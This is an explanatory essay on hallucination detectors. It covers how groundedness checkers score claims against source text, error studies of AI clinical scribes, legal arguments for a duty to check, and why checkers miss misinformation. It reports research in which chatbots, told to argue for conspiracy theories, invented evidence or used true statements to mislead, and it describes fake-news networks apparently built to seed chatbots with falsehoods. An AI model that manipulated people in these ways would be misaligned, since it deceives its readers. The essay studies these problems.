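# Ethical duties in publishing and deploying hallucination detectors: misinformation, privacy and the risk of false reassurance

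## How groundedness checkers work and what their approval means

A hallucination detector is a program that estimates whether text from an AI system contains false or unsupported statements. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, sometimes produce fluent statements, called hallucinations, that have no basis in fact or no basis in the document they were working from. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell detectors to companies that build chatbots, and research groups publish others that anyone can download.

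People disagree about what those who publish, sell or run hallucination detectors owe to everyone else. Some think anyone who puts AI answers before the public has a duty to check them automatically. Others think detectors are the wrong defence against misinformation, and a more cautious group accepts them only as an aid to a human reviewer. Much of the disagreement is about what a detector's approval means, which depends on how the detector works.

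### Grounded and true

The products from Amazon, Google and Microsoft are groundedness checkers, which compare an answer with a reference text, such as a document or a set of search results. The deployer (the organisation that runs the checker in its product) usually chooses that text. A claim is grounded, or "faithful", if the reference text supports it. This is different from factual accuracy, which depends on whether the claim is true.

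Suppose the correct adult dose of a drug is 5 mg a day, but a hospital leaflet gives 50 mg because of a typing error. A chatbot that answers from the leaflet writes "Take 50 mg a day." This answer is grounded but false, and a checker that works perfectly will approve it. A second chatbot, working from the same leaflet, writes "Take 5 mg a day" because the right figure was common in its training data. The checker will flag this answer as ungrounded, although it is true. Improving the checker would not change either verdict, because the error is in the leaflet. A source can also be wrong because it is out of date or because somebody planted a falsehood in it.

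The word "hallucination" covers both kinds of failure because its meaning has widened over time. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces it to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original. Researchers on summarisation then applied it to anything in a summary that the source did not support, even if it was true. Later the word spread to plain factual errors. It now commonly means a statement in AI-generated text that is false or that is not supported by the source it should rest on.

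Liu and colleagues argue that a verdict makes sense only once someone has specified which reference counts as true. In their example, a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, and a model, asked where Holmes lives, answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that a hallucination, while a researcher who studies general question answering might not. *HalluLens* (2025), a set of tests for language models, uses the word only for conflicts with the user's input or the training data, and notes that text free of hallucination in this sense can still be wrong, for instance because the facts have since changed.

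Checkers can also disagree about true statements that the source does not contain. Suppose the leaflet does not mention alcohol and the chatbot adds, correctly, that patients should avoid it. The instructions in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) count a claim as a hallucination when the context does not support it, even if it "might be true in the real world". *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) includes a definition that accepts correct details missing from the reference. Two checkers can therefore give different verdicts on the alcohol sentence even if both are working as designed.

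### Inside a checker

*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) describes HallDetect, a small research checker, in enough detail to follow how it works from start to finish.

A language model first splits the answer into claims. It is instructed to copy each claim exactly, including any mistakes, because if it corrected an error, the checker would examine a claim the answer never made. HallDetect extracts at most ten claims, so some claims in a longer answer may go unchecked even though the verdict covers the whole answer.

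The claims then have to make sense on their own. *TriQua* (2026) lists the kinds of words that prevent this: pronouns, phrases such as "the study", and relative times such as "next year". Some checkers rewrite each claim to fill in what these words refer to. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) points out that this rewriting, unlike splitting, adds information, which can be wrong. Making claims stand alone is HallDetect's main bottleneck, because a pronoun separated from the name it stands for can lead it to report a contradiction that does not exist.

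*ContextCheck* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a checker from a team at Zoom and two American universities, avoids the rewriting by checking each sentence alongside the reference text and all the earlier sentences of the answer. In one example, an answer introduces two phones, the Stellar Pro and the Orbit Lite, recommends "the former" for photography, and continues: "Its body is made of titanium." The specifications give the Stellar Pro a titanium body and the Orbit Lite an aluminium one. The sentence is correct if "its" means the Stellar Pro, but a program that picked the Orbit Lite would wrongly flag it. ContextCheck works out what such words refer to, looks for evidence, and labels the sentence attributable, not attributable or contradicted. On sentences that depend on earlier ones, it beat the strongest rivals by more than ten points on a standard accuracy measure. On sentences that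 stand alone, it was less than a point ahead of checkers of similar size, which is about what one would expect if its advantage came from using the earlier sentences.

Next comes the search for evidence. HallDetect cuts the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 roughly equal pieces, so that a claim meets the whole document, its sections and its individual sentences. An entailment model then compares the claim with every piece. This is a fairly small language model that takes two texts and estimates the probability that the first supports the second, contradicts it, or does neither. HallDetect keeps the highest probability of support and the highest probability of contradiction, which may come from different pieces, and subtracts:

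$$\text{Score}(c) = \max_k P(\text{support} \mid k, c) - \max_k P(\text{contradiction} \mid k, c)$$

Here $c$ is the claim and $k$ ranges over the pieces of the source. Oukelmoun and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a news story about a transit plan and a three-sentence summary of it, using made-up probabilities. The first claim, that the council approved a $4.2 million plan, gets 0.93 for support and 0.04 for contradiction, so its score is 0.93 − 0.04 = 0.89. The second claim, that the mayor opposed the plan, scores 0.18 − 0.86 = −0.68 because the story quotes her supporting it. The third claim, that there will be underground parking, which the story never mentions, scores 0.06 − 0.21 = −0.15.

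The last step turns the claim scores into one verdict. HallDetect subtracts their geometric mean (the $n$th root of the product of the $n$ scores) from 1. If any claim scores zero or less, the result is set to 1. The checker flags the answer when the result is at least 0.5, so the transit summary fails. Even when every score is positive, the choice of mean can change the verdict. Two claims that score 0.9 and 0.2 have a geometric mean of about 0.42, so the result is 0.58 and the checker flags the answer. With an ordinary average, the result would be 0.45 and the checker would approve it.

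Many checkers replace the entailment model with a general language model, which receives the source, the answer and a written rule and returns a verdict. With either design, the wrong dose passes. The claim "take 50 mg a day" meets a passage with the same figure in it, support is close to certain, and nothing from outside the leaflet enters the calculation. Oukelmoun and colleagues warn that their score concerns consistency with the source, "not real-world truth". (The same sentence treats a high score as the good result, when under their own formula a high score means a suspected hallucination. It is an easy slip to make, and a user of the tool could make it too.)

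Commercial products return something similar. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a service for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches documents and then writes an answer from them. The customer sends an answer and up to 200 passages, and in under half a second receives a support score from 0 to 1, with citations to the passages that back each claim. Customers can also request a score for each claim. The service treats each sentence as one claim and skips sentences such as "Here is what I found." In one example, the passages describe the film *Titanic*, and the answer is "Titanic was directed by James Cameron. It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet". Only the first sentence gets a citation, because the service requires support for the entire sentence, and Winslet was in the film but Pitt was not. The overall score is 0.54.

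Google Cloud's documentation says that number "loosely approximates" the fraction of claims that have support. If so, an answer with one invented sentence out of ten would score around 0.9, and a deployer who looked only at the overall score could easily let it through. HallDetect's rule, under which one bad claim fails the whole answer, would be much more likely to stop it. The documentation also says the score indicates the "overall accuracy" of the response, which is true only as far as the passages are accurate.

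Some detectors use no reference text, so they can work where there is no document to compare with. The detector in *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to each token (a word or part of a word) and to the most likely alternatives, and looks for patterns in how the model's uncertainty rises and falls through an answer. Others examine the model's internal states, or ask it the same question many times and measure how much the answers disagree. Approval from any of these detectors means roughly that the text does not show signs of a model guessing, not that a document supports it. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a survey of detectors and the tests used to grade them, calls consistency "only an indirect proxy for factual support". A model that had thoroughly learned the wrong dose could repeat it confidently every time.

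### Two kinds of error and the threshold

A groundedness checker can go wrong in two ways.

| | The reference text supports the claim | The reference text does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Checker approves** | Correct approval | False acceptance |
| **Checker flags** | False flag | Correct flag |

Technical papers usually call a false flag a false positive and a false acceptance a false negative. If a product marks only suspect sentences, every unmarked sentence looks approved, so approval here includes leaving a sentence unmarked. The table also has no cell for the wrong dose. Approving "50 mg" counts as a correct approval because the leaflet supports it. A published error rate for a groundedness checker therefore leaves out every falsehood that came from the source.

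The threshold affects how many errors are false acceptances and how many are false rejections. For example, a checker might score six claims, with higher scores meaning stronger support. The three claims that the reference text supports get 0.95, 0.80 and 0.65, and the three it doesn't support get 0.75, 0.40 and 0.10. With a threshold of 0.5, the checker approves all three supported claims but also the unsupported one at 0.75. With a threshold of 0.9, it approves no unsupported claims but rejects two supported ones. No threshold gets all six right, because the unsupported claim at 0.75 outscores the supported one at 0.65, and only a better checker could fix that.

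Amazon leaves this choice to the customer. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* explains that a higher threshold lowers the chance that users see hallucinated content but also blocks more sound answers. A threshold of 1, which the service does not allow, would block all of them. The service's default tier lowers an answer's score for anything the source does not state, including reasonable inferences, while its other tier allows for reasoning and conversation. The same answer can get different scores from the two, so a threshold such as 0.7 has a fixed meaning only within a particular checker, and AWS advises customers who switch tiers to retest their thresholds on their own data.

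HallDetect errs on the side of flagging, on the reasoning that a missed hallucination is worse than a false alarm in an audit. In other settings, which error is worse depends on who sees the verdict and what happens next.

### Four uses

A deployer can let the checker act before anyone sees the answer. Amazon's service can replace a failing answer with a preset message, and Microsoft's can rewrite it. In an example from Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*, the answer names a patient as Kevin where the source has Jane, and the service changes the name to "Jane". Given the faulty leaflet, the same feature would probably change a correct 5 mg to 50 mg. Microsoft tells customers to keep their sources accurate and up to date, "particularly in sensitive fields like healthcare". But a reader who gets only the rewritten answer has no sign that it was changed, so only the deployer is in a position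 to catch the mistake.

The second use is to show the verdict to the reader as a label. In 2024 Google's Gemini chatbot had a button for this. According to Google's *Double-check responses from Gemini Apps*, a green highlight meant that a web search had found content likely to be similar to the statement. Orange meant that it had found content likely to be different, or nothing relevant. A statement had no highlight if Google had too little information to evaluate it or if it was not meant as fact. The reader makes the decision here and can follow the link, so it matters that readers understand the colours. Someone who took green to mean "true" would be going beyond Google's definition.

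A deployer can also use a checker for monitoring. Amazon's service has a setting that reports what the check detected without acting on the answer, and a company could run a checker over stored conversations. The results may help the company find a faulty document or a topic on which its chatbot often makes mistakes. They come too late for someone who has already acted on a bad answer, unless the company tells that person. Monitoring also means keeping conversations, or at least passing them to another program, which the people in them may not expect.

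Finally, someone can run a checker on documents that other people wrote. Google Cloud states that its service will check any text, including a "human-generated blurb", so an editor could use it on a contributor's article, or a manager on an employee's report. The other three uses check machine-written text, but here a false flag counts against a person, who may not know that a check took place and may have relied on a good source that the checker never had. A flag is also not evidence that the author used AI, since people make unsupported claims too.

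## The case for a duty to check AI answers automatically

The argument for a duty to run hallucination detectors has four steps:

1. False statements in AI-generated text do harm, and the companies that produce the text can foresee it.
2. Readers cannot check the text as fast as AI systems produce it.
3. A program can check it quickly and cheaply.
4. A company that leaves out a cheap precaution against a foreseeable harm is negligent, meaning that it has failed to take reasonable care.

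If all four hold, anyone who puts AI answers before the public ought to check them automatically first.

Clinical notes are a good test case. AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note, are now common in medicine. Each note can be checked against the transcript, and several teams have counted the errors. In an example from Khalil's *Hardening The Shell*, a patient mentions taking paracetamol for headaches "when needed", and the note records 500 mg twice daily. Another clinician who adjusts the treatment on that basis is relying on an invented dose. Khalil is an engineer at Tortus, which sells a scribe with a built-in checker, so he has a commercial interest in the argument.

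### Harm that companies can foresee

In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, who does research at HEC Paris, has been collecting court decisions from around the world that deal with material AI made up. His online list has passed 2,000 entries, as Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. Most involve people representing themselves. A separate United Kingdom tally kept by the barrister Matthew Lee has reached 100 confirmed or suspected cases (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee, 2026).

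These totals include only the cases somebody caught, and they don't give a rate because nobody knows how many filings used AI. Those limits hardly matter for foreseeability, because after three years of such cases, no company selling a chatbot can claim it couldn't have foreseen that the chatbot would invent a precedent.

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports error rates for clinical notes written by language models. In each of 18 experiments, a model wrote notes from 25 primary care transcripts. Fifty doctors took part in the review, with two checking every sentence of each note against the transcript and a senior clinician settling disagreements. Of 12,999 note sentences, 191 (1.47%) contained hallucinations. The reviewers rated 84 of these (44%) as major, meaning that they could change the patient's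 diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The doctors also found 1,712 omissions of clinically relevant information among 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%) and rated 286 of them (16.7%) as major.

Because a note has about 29 sentences, even a rate of 1.47% can affect many notes. The 450 notes contained 84 major hallucinations, an average of nearly one for every five notes.

That average is probably too high for a finished product, because the team was trying out different prompts and workflows, and some made the results worse. In one experiment the model first had to extract a list of facts from the transcript, and its 25 notes contained 25 major hallucinations, almost a third of the total for all 18 experiments. Asgari and colleagues also cite an estimate that notes written by people contain, on average, at least one error and four omissions. An advocate of checking can accept this,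 since a precaution that takes little effort may be worth taking even if the model makes no more errors than a doctor.

In *One note in three*, a later audit of products already on sale, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) put the same 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the 565 notes. Two scribes wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations. In one of those calls, the clinician had said aloud that an examination was impossible, but the note still described the patient's rash.

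Fox and colleagues used language models to find the errors, then told two model reviewers, one of them the same model that had done the searching, to reject each finding if they defensibly could. Clinicians who judged a sample of the surviving findings upheld 32 of 33. But the measured error rate depends heavily on the reviewers' instructions. Under a lenient instruction instead of the strict one, the share of candidate errors that a reviewer confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of sampled notes had a verified failure. Even 28% is enough to support a duty to check, though anyone who quotes a single error rate for AI scribes should say which standard produced it.

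Neither study followed patients to see whether anyone came to harm. What they establish is that errors capable of changing someone's care are common.

### Readers and the volume of text

The clinician who signs an AI scribe's note is supposed to read it carefully. Tortus produces about 5,000 notes on a typical day, which at 29 sentences each is roughly 145,000 sentences. No single team could read that much, but the work is divided among many clinicians who were present at the consultations and can manage 29 sentences per note.

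Advocates of automatic checking point to clinicians' limited time and attention. Khalil writes that scribes reduce 15 minutes of typing to seconds, and that asking busy clinicians to fix flagged errors "adds friction". A clinician who checked every sentence against memory would lose some of the time the scribe had saved.

People who check AI output may also become less attentive over time. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which firms explore with the regulator how existing rules apply to their products. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* describes a February 2025 workshop where clinicians, regulators and researchers warned that even experienced reviewers may miss hallucinations. Its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) concludes that people may examine a product's output less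 closely once it has proved reliable, and that human oversight may therefore be inadequate as a "fixed" safety control. This conclusion rests mainly on what workshop participants expected, not on measurements of clinicians at work. The agency suggests tracking how long clinicians spend on a note and how much they edit it, which would help show whether their attention does fade.

Court filings fit the premise less well. Looking up a case citation is quick, and Free Law Project, where Hicks writes, offers free tools for it. The lawyers in the Manhattan case could have checked their citations but didn't. It is more accurate to say that many readers do not check, whether or not they could, and that companies know this. That is still enough for the argument if companies have to design for how readers actually behave.

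### What a cheap check catches

Tortus calls its groundedness checker The Shell. Depending on the setting, it deletes or rewrites any passage that the transcript does not support, and it checks each rewrite the same way before accepting it. X-on, a Tortus partner, says in *How The Shell supports reliable AI for clinicians* that users do not currently see these edits. The clinician reviews and signs the corrected version.

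Tortus has run its detectors on more than 500,000 consultations. From September to December 2025 it also tested The Shell in the background of its live service, without changing the notes clinicians received. Khalil reports that the share of notes free of hallucinations rose from about 34% to more than 86%, and that the number of hallucinations fell by 93%, from 81,253 to 5,919.

These figures are inconsistent. Khalil describes the test set as consultations in which the detectors had already found unsupported claims, and gives its size as over 130,000 in one place and over 150,000 in another. But if every note had an unsupported claim, 34% of them could not have been free of hallucinations. Even if 130,000 was the total number of notes, including clean ones, 66% of them would be about 86,000 notes with at least one hallucination, which is more than the 81,253 hallucinations Tortus counted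 altogether. The count may come from a smaller sample, but Khalil does not say so.

A more basic problem is that the same checks were apparently used to guide the corrections and grade the results. If so, "hallucination-free" means that The Shell's own checks flagged nothing more, and any wrong answer they accepted would count as a success.

Tortus also took The Shell through the AI Airlock, and its account appears in the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026). Tortus measured precision, the share of a note's text segments supported by the transcript or the clinician's own typed context. On real consultations, precision averaged 0.970 without Tortus's safety systems and 0.989 with them. Unsupported segments fell from 3.0% to 1.1%, a useful reduction of a little under two-thirds, but well short of 93%.

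Tortus then used a language model to identify which unsupported statements could affect a diagnosis, a prescription or another clinical decision. Without the safety systems, 39% of real notes contained at least one such statement, and 20% still did with them.

The MHRA concluded that The Shell "remained consistently effective across both environments", meaning simulated and real consultations. Advocates can fairly cite this, but Tortus carried out the tests and analysis, and the agency only helped to shape the questions and methods. Tortus also made the recommendation that all such products should consider a hallucination reduction system. None of the MHRA's own 31 recommendations in the Phase 2 programme report would require one. The agency also concluded, from a separate NHS project on discharge summaries, that a language model acting as judge is not sufficient as the only safeguard.

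Checkers of this kind are also much better at finding what a note adds than what it leaves out. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built pairs of clinical notes that were identical except for one planted error, and measured how often a language model scored the flawed note below the clean one. Across eight designs, this rate ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered statement, and from 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission, where 0.5 is chance. The models did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The cheaper of two methods that did this caught 36.9% of notes with a missing fact and falsely flagged 6.2% of sound ones.

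Groundedness checkers don't detect omissions, which limits their benefit. In the study by Asgari and colleagues, doctors found 84 major hallucinations and 286 major omissions. A perfect groundedness checker would have removed only the hallucinations, which were fewer than a quarter of the major errors.

Preventing hallucinations can also produce more omissions. The MHRA's workshop report includes a test of SmartGuideline, a tool that answers clinicians' questions from official guidance and declines when it cannot find the relevant information. It produced no major hallucinations in 333 tests, while a general GPT model produced 6 in 80. But SmartGuideline wrongly declined to answer in 35 of its tests, which the GPT model never did. SmartGuideline's developers later worked on reducing these refusals.

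Improving the prompt is another cheap precaution. When Asgari and colleagues rewrote the prompt between two of their experiments, major hallucinations fell from 4 to 1 and major omissions fell from 24 to 10. This appears to be the source of the "75% major hallucination reduction" on Tortus's product page, *The Shell*, which credits the journal that published the study. If so, the figure rests on three fewer major hallucinations in 25 notes, and the reduction came from a better prompt, not a checker. Anyone who argues for checkers because they are cheap should also want firms to improve their prompts.

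### From a cheap precaution to negligence

The American law professor Eugene Volokh made the best-known legal version of the argument before most of these tools existed. In *Large Libel Models* (2023), Volokh considers whether AI companies should be liable when their programs produce false statements that damage someone's reputation. He compares such a program to a product with a defective design. Under that approach, an injured person points to a reasonable alternative design that would have avoided the injury, and the court asks whether the company should have used it.

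Volokh's main example is a program that invents quotations. A company could check that any quotation in an answer exists in the training data, and failing to do so might be negligent. He adds two other possibilities in *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, a post on his group blog, The Volokh Conspiracy. If checking quotations proved infeasible, the program could stop using quotation marks, which readers take as a sign that the words are real. It could also recheck its answers automatically, at least when they seem to accuse someone of misconduct.

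The idea of automatic rechecking came from a test in which Volokh asked ChatGPT for American law professors who had been convicted of crimes. It named a real professor and described plagiarism allegations. When he asked for more detail, it apologised and wrote that there were no such allegations. Many reasonable users would stop after the first question and never see the correction. Volokh argues that if the program can find the mistake when someone asks a follow-up question, perhaps a reasonable design would have it check before answering.

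He also thinks it matters whether a company considered the danger at all. OpenAI's 100-page document on GPT-4 covered many kinds of harmful output, but he found no mention of libel, defamation or reputation in it.

In The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, Volokh accepts that juries may misjudge which designs are feasible, that even successful defences are expensive, and that small companies may be unable to get insurance. Liability might also lead companies to limit what their programs output about real people, which would deprive the public of accurate information as well as false. He answers that the same is true of other industries, where the law has generally allowed such claims on the theory that innovation should not come at the expense of the people it injures. He calls the balance "a hard call".

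Another defence is that an AI answer is only a starting point. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Stab Theory* describes this as perhaps the strongest argument for protecting companies from libel claims. This argument is weaker for a clinical note, which goes into the patient's record, where other clinicians use it to decide on treatment.

This gives only limited support to a general duty to run hallucination detectors. Volokh was writing about damage to reputation under American law, and negligence is not enough to win every libel case there. Public officials and public figures have to prove more. He also made his suggestions conditional on the checks being feasible. Commercial groundedness checkers make that condition easier to meet, since Google's takes less than half a second. But whether a quotation appears in its source, or whether a court case exists, is unusually easy to check because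 it can be looked up. Deciding whether a transcript supports "takes paracetamol twice daily" requires a judgement about meaning, which a checker can get wrong. The charge of negligence is therefore strongest against a company that skips a simple lookup, and weaker when the available check is less reliable.

### Whether an imperfect check still helps

Advocates need only show that a checker leaves people better off than having none, and a rough calculation suggests that even an imperfect one should do so easily. At the rate that Asgari and colleagues found, 1,000 notes would contain about 187 major hallucinations. A checker that removed 60% of them, slightly less than the reduction in unsupported text that Tortus measured, would take out 112 and leave 75.

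Opponents dispute this calculation's assumption that nothing else changes. The benefit shrinks if the checker deletes true statements, and it could disappear if clinicians read notes less carefully because they believe a machine has already checked them.

Advocates reply that an imperfect precaution is better than none. Without the checker, the notes would have contained the 75 remaining errors and 112 others. Clinicians may also become less careful with any scribe that is usually right, so withholding the checker would not necessarily keep them alert. A checker that works out of sight, as The Shell does, also avoids adding a green label that clinicians might trust too much. But a clinician who does not know what the checker changed is less likely to notice a bad correction.

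## The case against relying on checkers to fight misinformation

A groundedness checker suits clinical notes because it compares them with a transcript, which is normally a good record of what the doctor and patient said. Questions about the news are harder because the chatbot usually answers from web pages, and the checker compares the answer with those same pages. Critics argue that misinformation (false or misleading claims that spread among the public) will often pass this test. Some sources are false, reliable ones lag behind events, and true statements can mislead. People who deceive on purpose also will not run a checker on their own claims.

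### False sources

In 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked chatbots how many Taiwanese people had signed a petition to impeach President Lai Ching-te. DeepSeek answered that more than a third of the population had, citing the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Microsoft's Copilot cited an article whose headline said eight million people had signed. The article appeared on AmigoNews.net, one of a network of fake news sites that the Chinese government reportedly controls. The claim is false, but it matches the sources, so a checker that compared either answer with the cited article should approve it.

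The best-known estimate of how often this happens comes from the NewsGuard report *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025). It describes the Pravda network, which published 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to influence chatbots more than human readers. Ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time.

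*LLMs grooming or data voids?* disputes the scale of the problem. On 22 April 2025, its researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions, using four separate copies of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers (8%), but only four of those answers used the sites to support a falsehood. The researchers also criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions, for not publishing all of them, and for grouping answers that labelled a claim as disinformation with answers that repeated it.

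Neither figure measures how often ordinary users encounter these falsehoods, because both teams built their questions around known false claims. Chatbots have also changed since those tests. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a newer experiment, run with NewsGuard, in which popular chatbots mostly challenged false claims spread by foreign states. AI summaries above search results did so less often, but still in most cases.

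The Pravda citations came almost entirely from questions about obscure details, which the researchers attribute to "data voids", topics on which reliable outlets have published little. If a search on such a topic finds only the fake article, a checker that scores claims as HallDetect does might give 0.95 for support and 0.02 for contradiction, for a clear pass at 0.93. If the search also found an article refuting the claim, contradiction might rise to 0.95, the score would drop to zero, and the answer would fail. The checker therefore works best on topics with good coverage, and fails on those where readers would also struggle to find a second source.

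In the same audit, however, at most four of the 21 answers that supported a false claim relied on a Pravda page. A checker might have caught some of the other 17, if no other page supported them.

Web access alone does not stop chatbots from repeating false claims. A NewsGuard audit from August 2025, excerpted in beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, found false claims in 35% of answers, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same year, as chatbots began searching the live web, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. If all the other answers refuted the false claim, as in NewsGuard's usual scoring, refutations also rose, from about 51% to 65%. Web access seems to have replaced refusals with a mix of false claims and refutations.

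A stronger reply is that deployers can choose better reference texts. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes an experiment in which researchers gave language models summaries of articles by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. The best set-up scored 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives each type of verdict equal weight, compared with 0.27 without the summaries. This is strong evidence that the reference text can matter more than the program reading it. It also means that PolitiFact's journalists had already done the hard part by investigating the claims.

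Showing readers the sources helps too, but it has limits. Schlichtkrull, Ousidhoum and Vlachos (2023), in *The Intended Uses of Automated Fact-Checking Artefacts*, warn that a system may retrieve many documents that all derive from one source, and that readers may mistake the number of documents for independent confirmation. A network that publishes millions of articles could readily exploit this.

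### Misleading people with true statements

A text can mislead through accurate statements, and giving a groundedness checker better sources would not help it catch this. The checker usually tests claims one at a time, but the false impression may come from how the writer selected and arranged them.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters in four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only those who gave a rating between 25 and 75 went on to exchange messages with a language model, which the researchers had instructed to argue for or against the theory. They then rated their belief again.

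In an experiment with 814 people, OpenAI's GPT-4o was allowed to invent evidence, and when it argued for the theory, belief rose by an average of 11.9 points. Another 818 people talked to the same model instructed to use only accurate and truthful arguments, and belief rose by 4.55 points.

The smaller average combines two different outcomes. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote the theory, it did not, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it presented the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the other 85%, where the model argued for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as when it was free to lie.

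The researchers also ran an automated fact-check, much like a hallucination detector. One program split the model's messages into claims, and another, with web access, scored each claim for accuracy. With the accuracy instruction, the second program rated 5.9% of the claims supporting the conspiracy theories as false, down from 22.8% without the instruction. Such a checker would have approved most of what the model wrote.

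The remaining false claims could explain some of the effect, but probably not all of it. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by about five points. That figure comes from only 94 conversations and an analysis the researchers chose after seeing the data.

Costello and colleagues call this tactic paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. For example, a chatbot could correctly state that a government once ran secret experiments on its citizens and that it still withholds some of the files. A reader might conclude that the experiments continue. Both statements have good sources, and the chatbot never says that the experiments continue, so the checker has no such claim to examine. It misses the missing context much as it would miss a symptom left out of a clinical note.

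The experiment has limits. The researchers did not preregister it, and they describe its results as exploratory. All participants were already undecided, and they gave their second rating right after a conversation that typically lasted about five minutes. The 64% figure also excludes theories for which the model declined to make a case, which may have been the hardest to defend with facts.

Defenders of checkers can point out that requiring accuracy cut the overall effect by roughly two-thirds, while the model remained about as persuasive when it argued against a theory. But much of that reduction came because the instruction led the model to change sides. A checker that only removes false sentences from a finished answer would not do that. Its benefit would probably be closer to the 36% reduction in conversations where the model did argue for the theory, which would still be worthwhile.

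The final experiment, with 1,272 people, offers more support for checkers. It used four leading models of the time, again allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 all raised belief in the theories, and between 41% and 89% of their supporting claims were false. An accurate fact-checker could have caught many of these. But GPT-5.2 argued for the theory in only 21.4% of the conversations where the researchers told it to, and belief fell by 14 points on average. OpenAI achieved this through the model's own behaviour, without a separate checker.

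### Reliable sources lag behind events

Even honest sources take time to catch up with events. NewsGuard (2025) tested 11 chatbots that June and found false information in 94 of 330 answers. The chatbots most often repeated the false claim that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown into Iran during its war with Israel. NewsGuard concluded that chatbots are especially vulnerable to false reports about fast-moving events.

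Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began testing this delay in February 2026. Before publishing a fact check, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and several versions of Gemini a neutral question about the claim. They asked again after the article appeared. In the first five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. Some of the errors involved several chatbots.

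Chatbots often corrected their errors after publication. Every chatbot that had treated a fake photograph of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real later corrected itself. However, two Gemini models continued to describe an AI-generated image of Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II mission, as real. Grok withdrew a false statement about Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then falsely wrote that he was not the mayor.

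Google objected that Full Fact had used out-of-date models through a developer channel, and said that when Google retested the same claims on the Gemini website, it consistently debunked them. OpenAI also said that the test did not reflect the normal ChatGPT experience, and that using links to social media posts instead of the images or videos themselves made a difference. Full Fact reports 39 errors but not the total number of answers, so readers cannot calculate an error rate. Most of the errors concern images and videos, which a checker that compares text with text could not judge.

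The tests still illustrate the problem with checkers. Until someone investigates a false claim, a search may find only posts that repeat it, and a checker using those posts will approve it. If the search finds nothing, the checker will flag the claim as unsupported, but it will also flag a true report of something that happened ten minutes ago. Once a fact check is available, the checker can reach the right verdict, but many people may already have read the claim.

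Sources can also be out of date. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from its AI benchmark, Full Fact asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks and assessed the answers to 22 of those questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive civic questions. But the models sometimes presented outdated information as current, or gave the rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

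A groundedness checker tests whether an answer agrees with its source, so it could approve an answer that gives last year's benefit rate if the source is last year's page. It could also approve an answer that takes a rule from a page about England and leaves out that Scotland has a different one, unless it notices that the page supports a narrower claim.

Deployers can reduce these errors by removing old pages and recording where each rule applies. A hospital or a benefits office can do this because it controls a limited set of documents. This is much harder for the operator of a chatbot that answers questions about anything in the news.

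### People who deceive on purpose

Someone who uses AI to write a false story has no reason to run a hallucination detector on it, or to act on the result. A propaganda site could even benefit from a detector by submitting its own articles to Google's service as the reference text and advertising the high score.

Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that AI-generated false content now makes up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks. This figure covers only the claims Full Fact chose to investigate, not all misinformation, and some of the people who made or shared the content may not have intended to deceive anyone. Where they did, a checker can help only if somebody else runs it, such as a social media company, a newsroom or a reader, and each would need to decide what to do after a flag.

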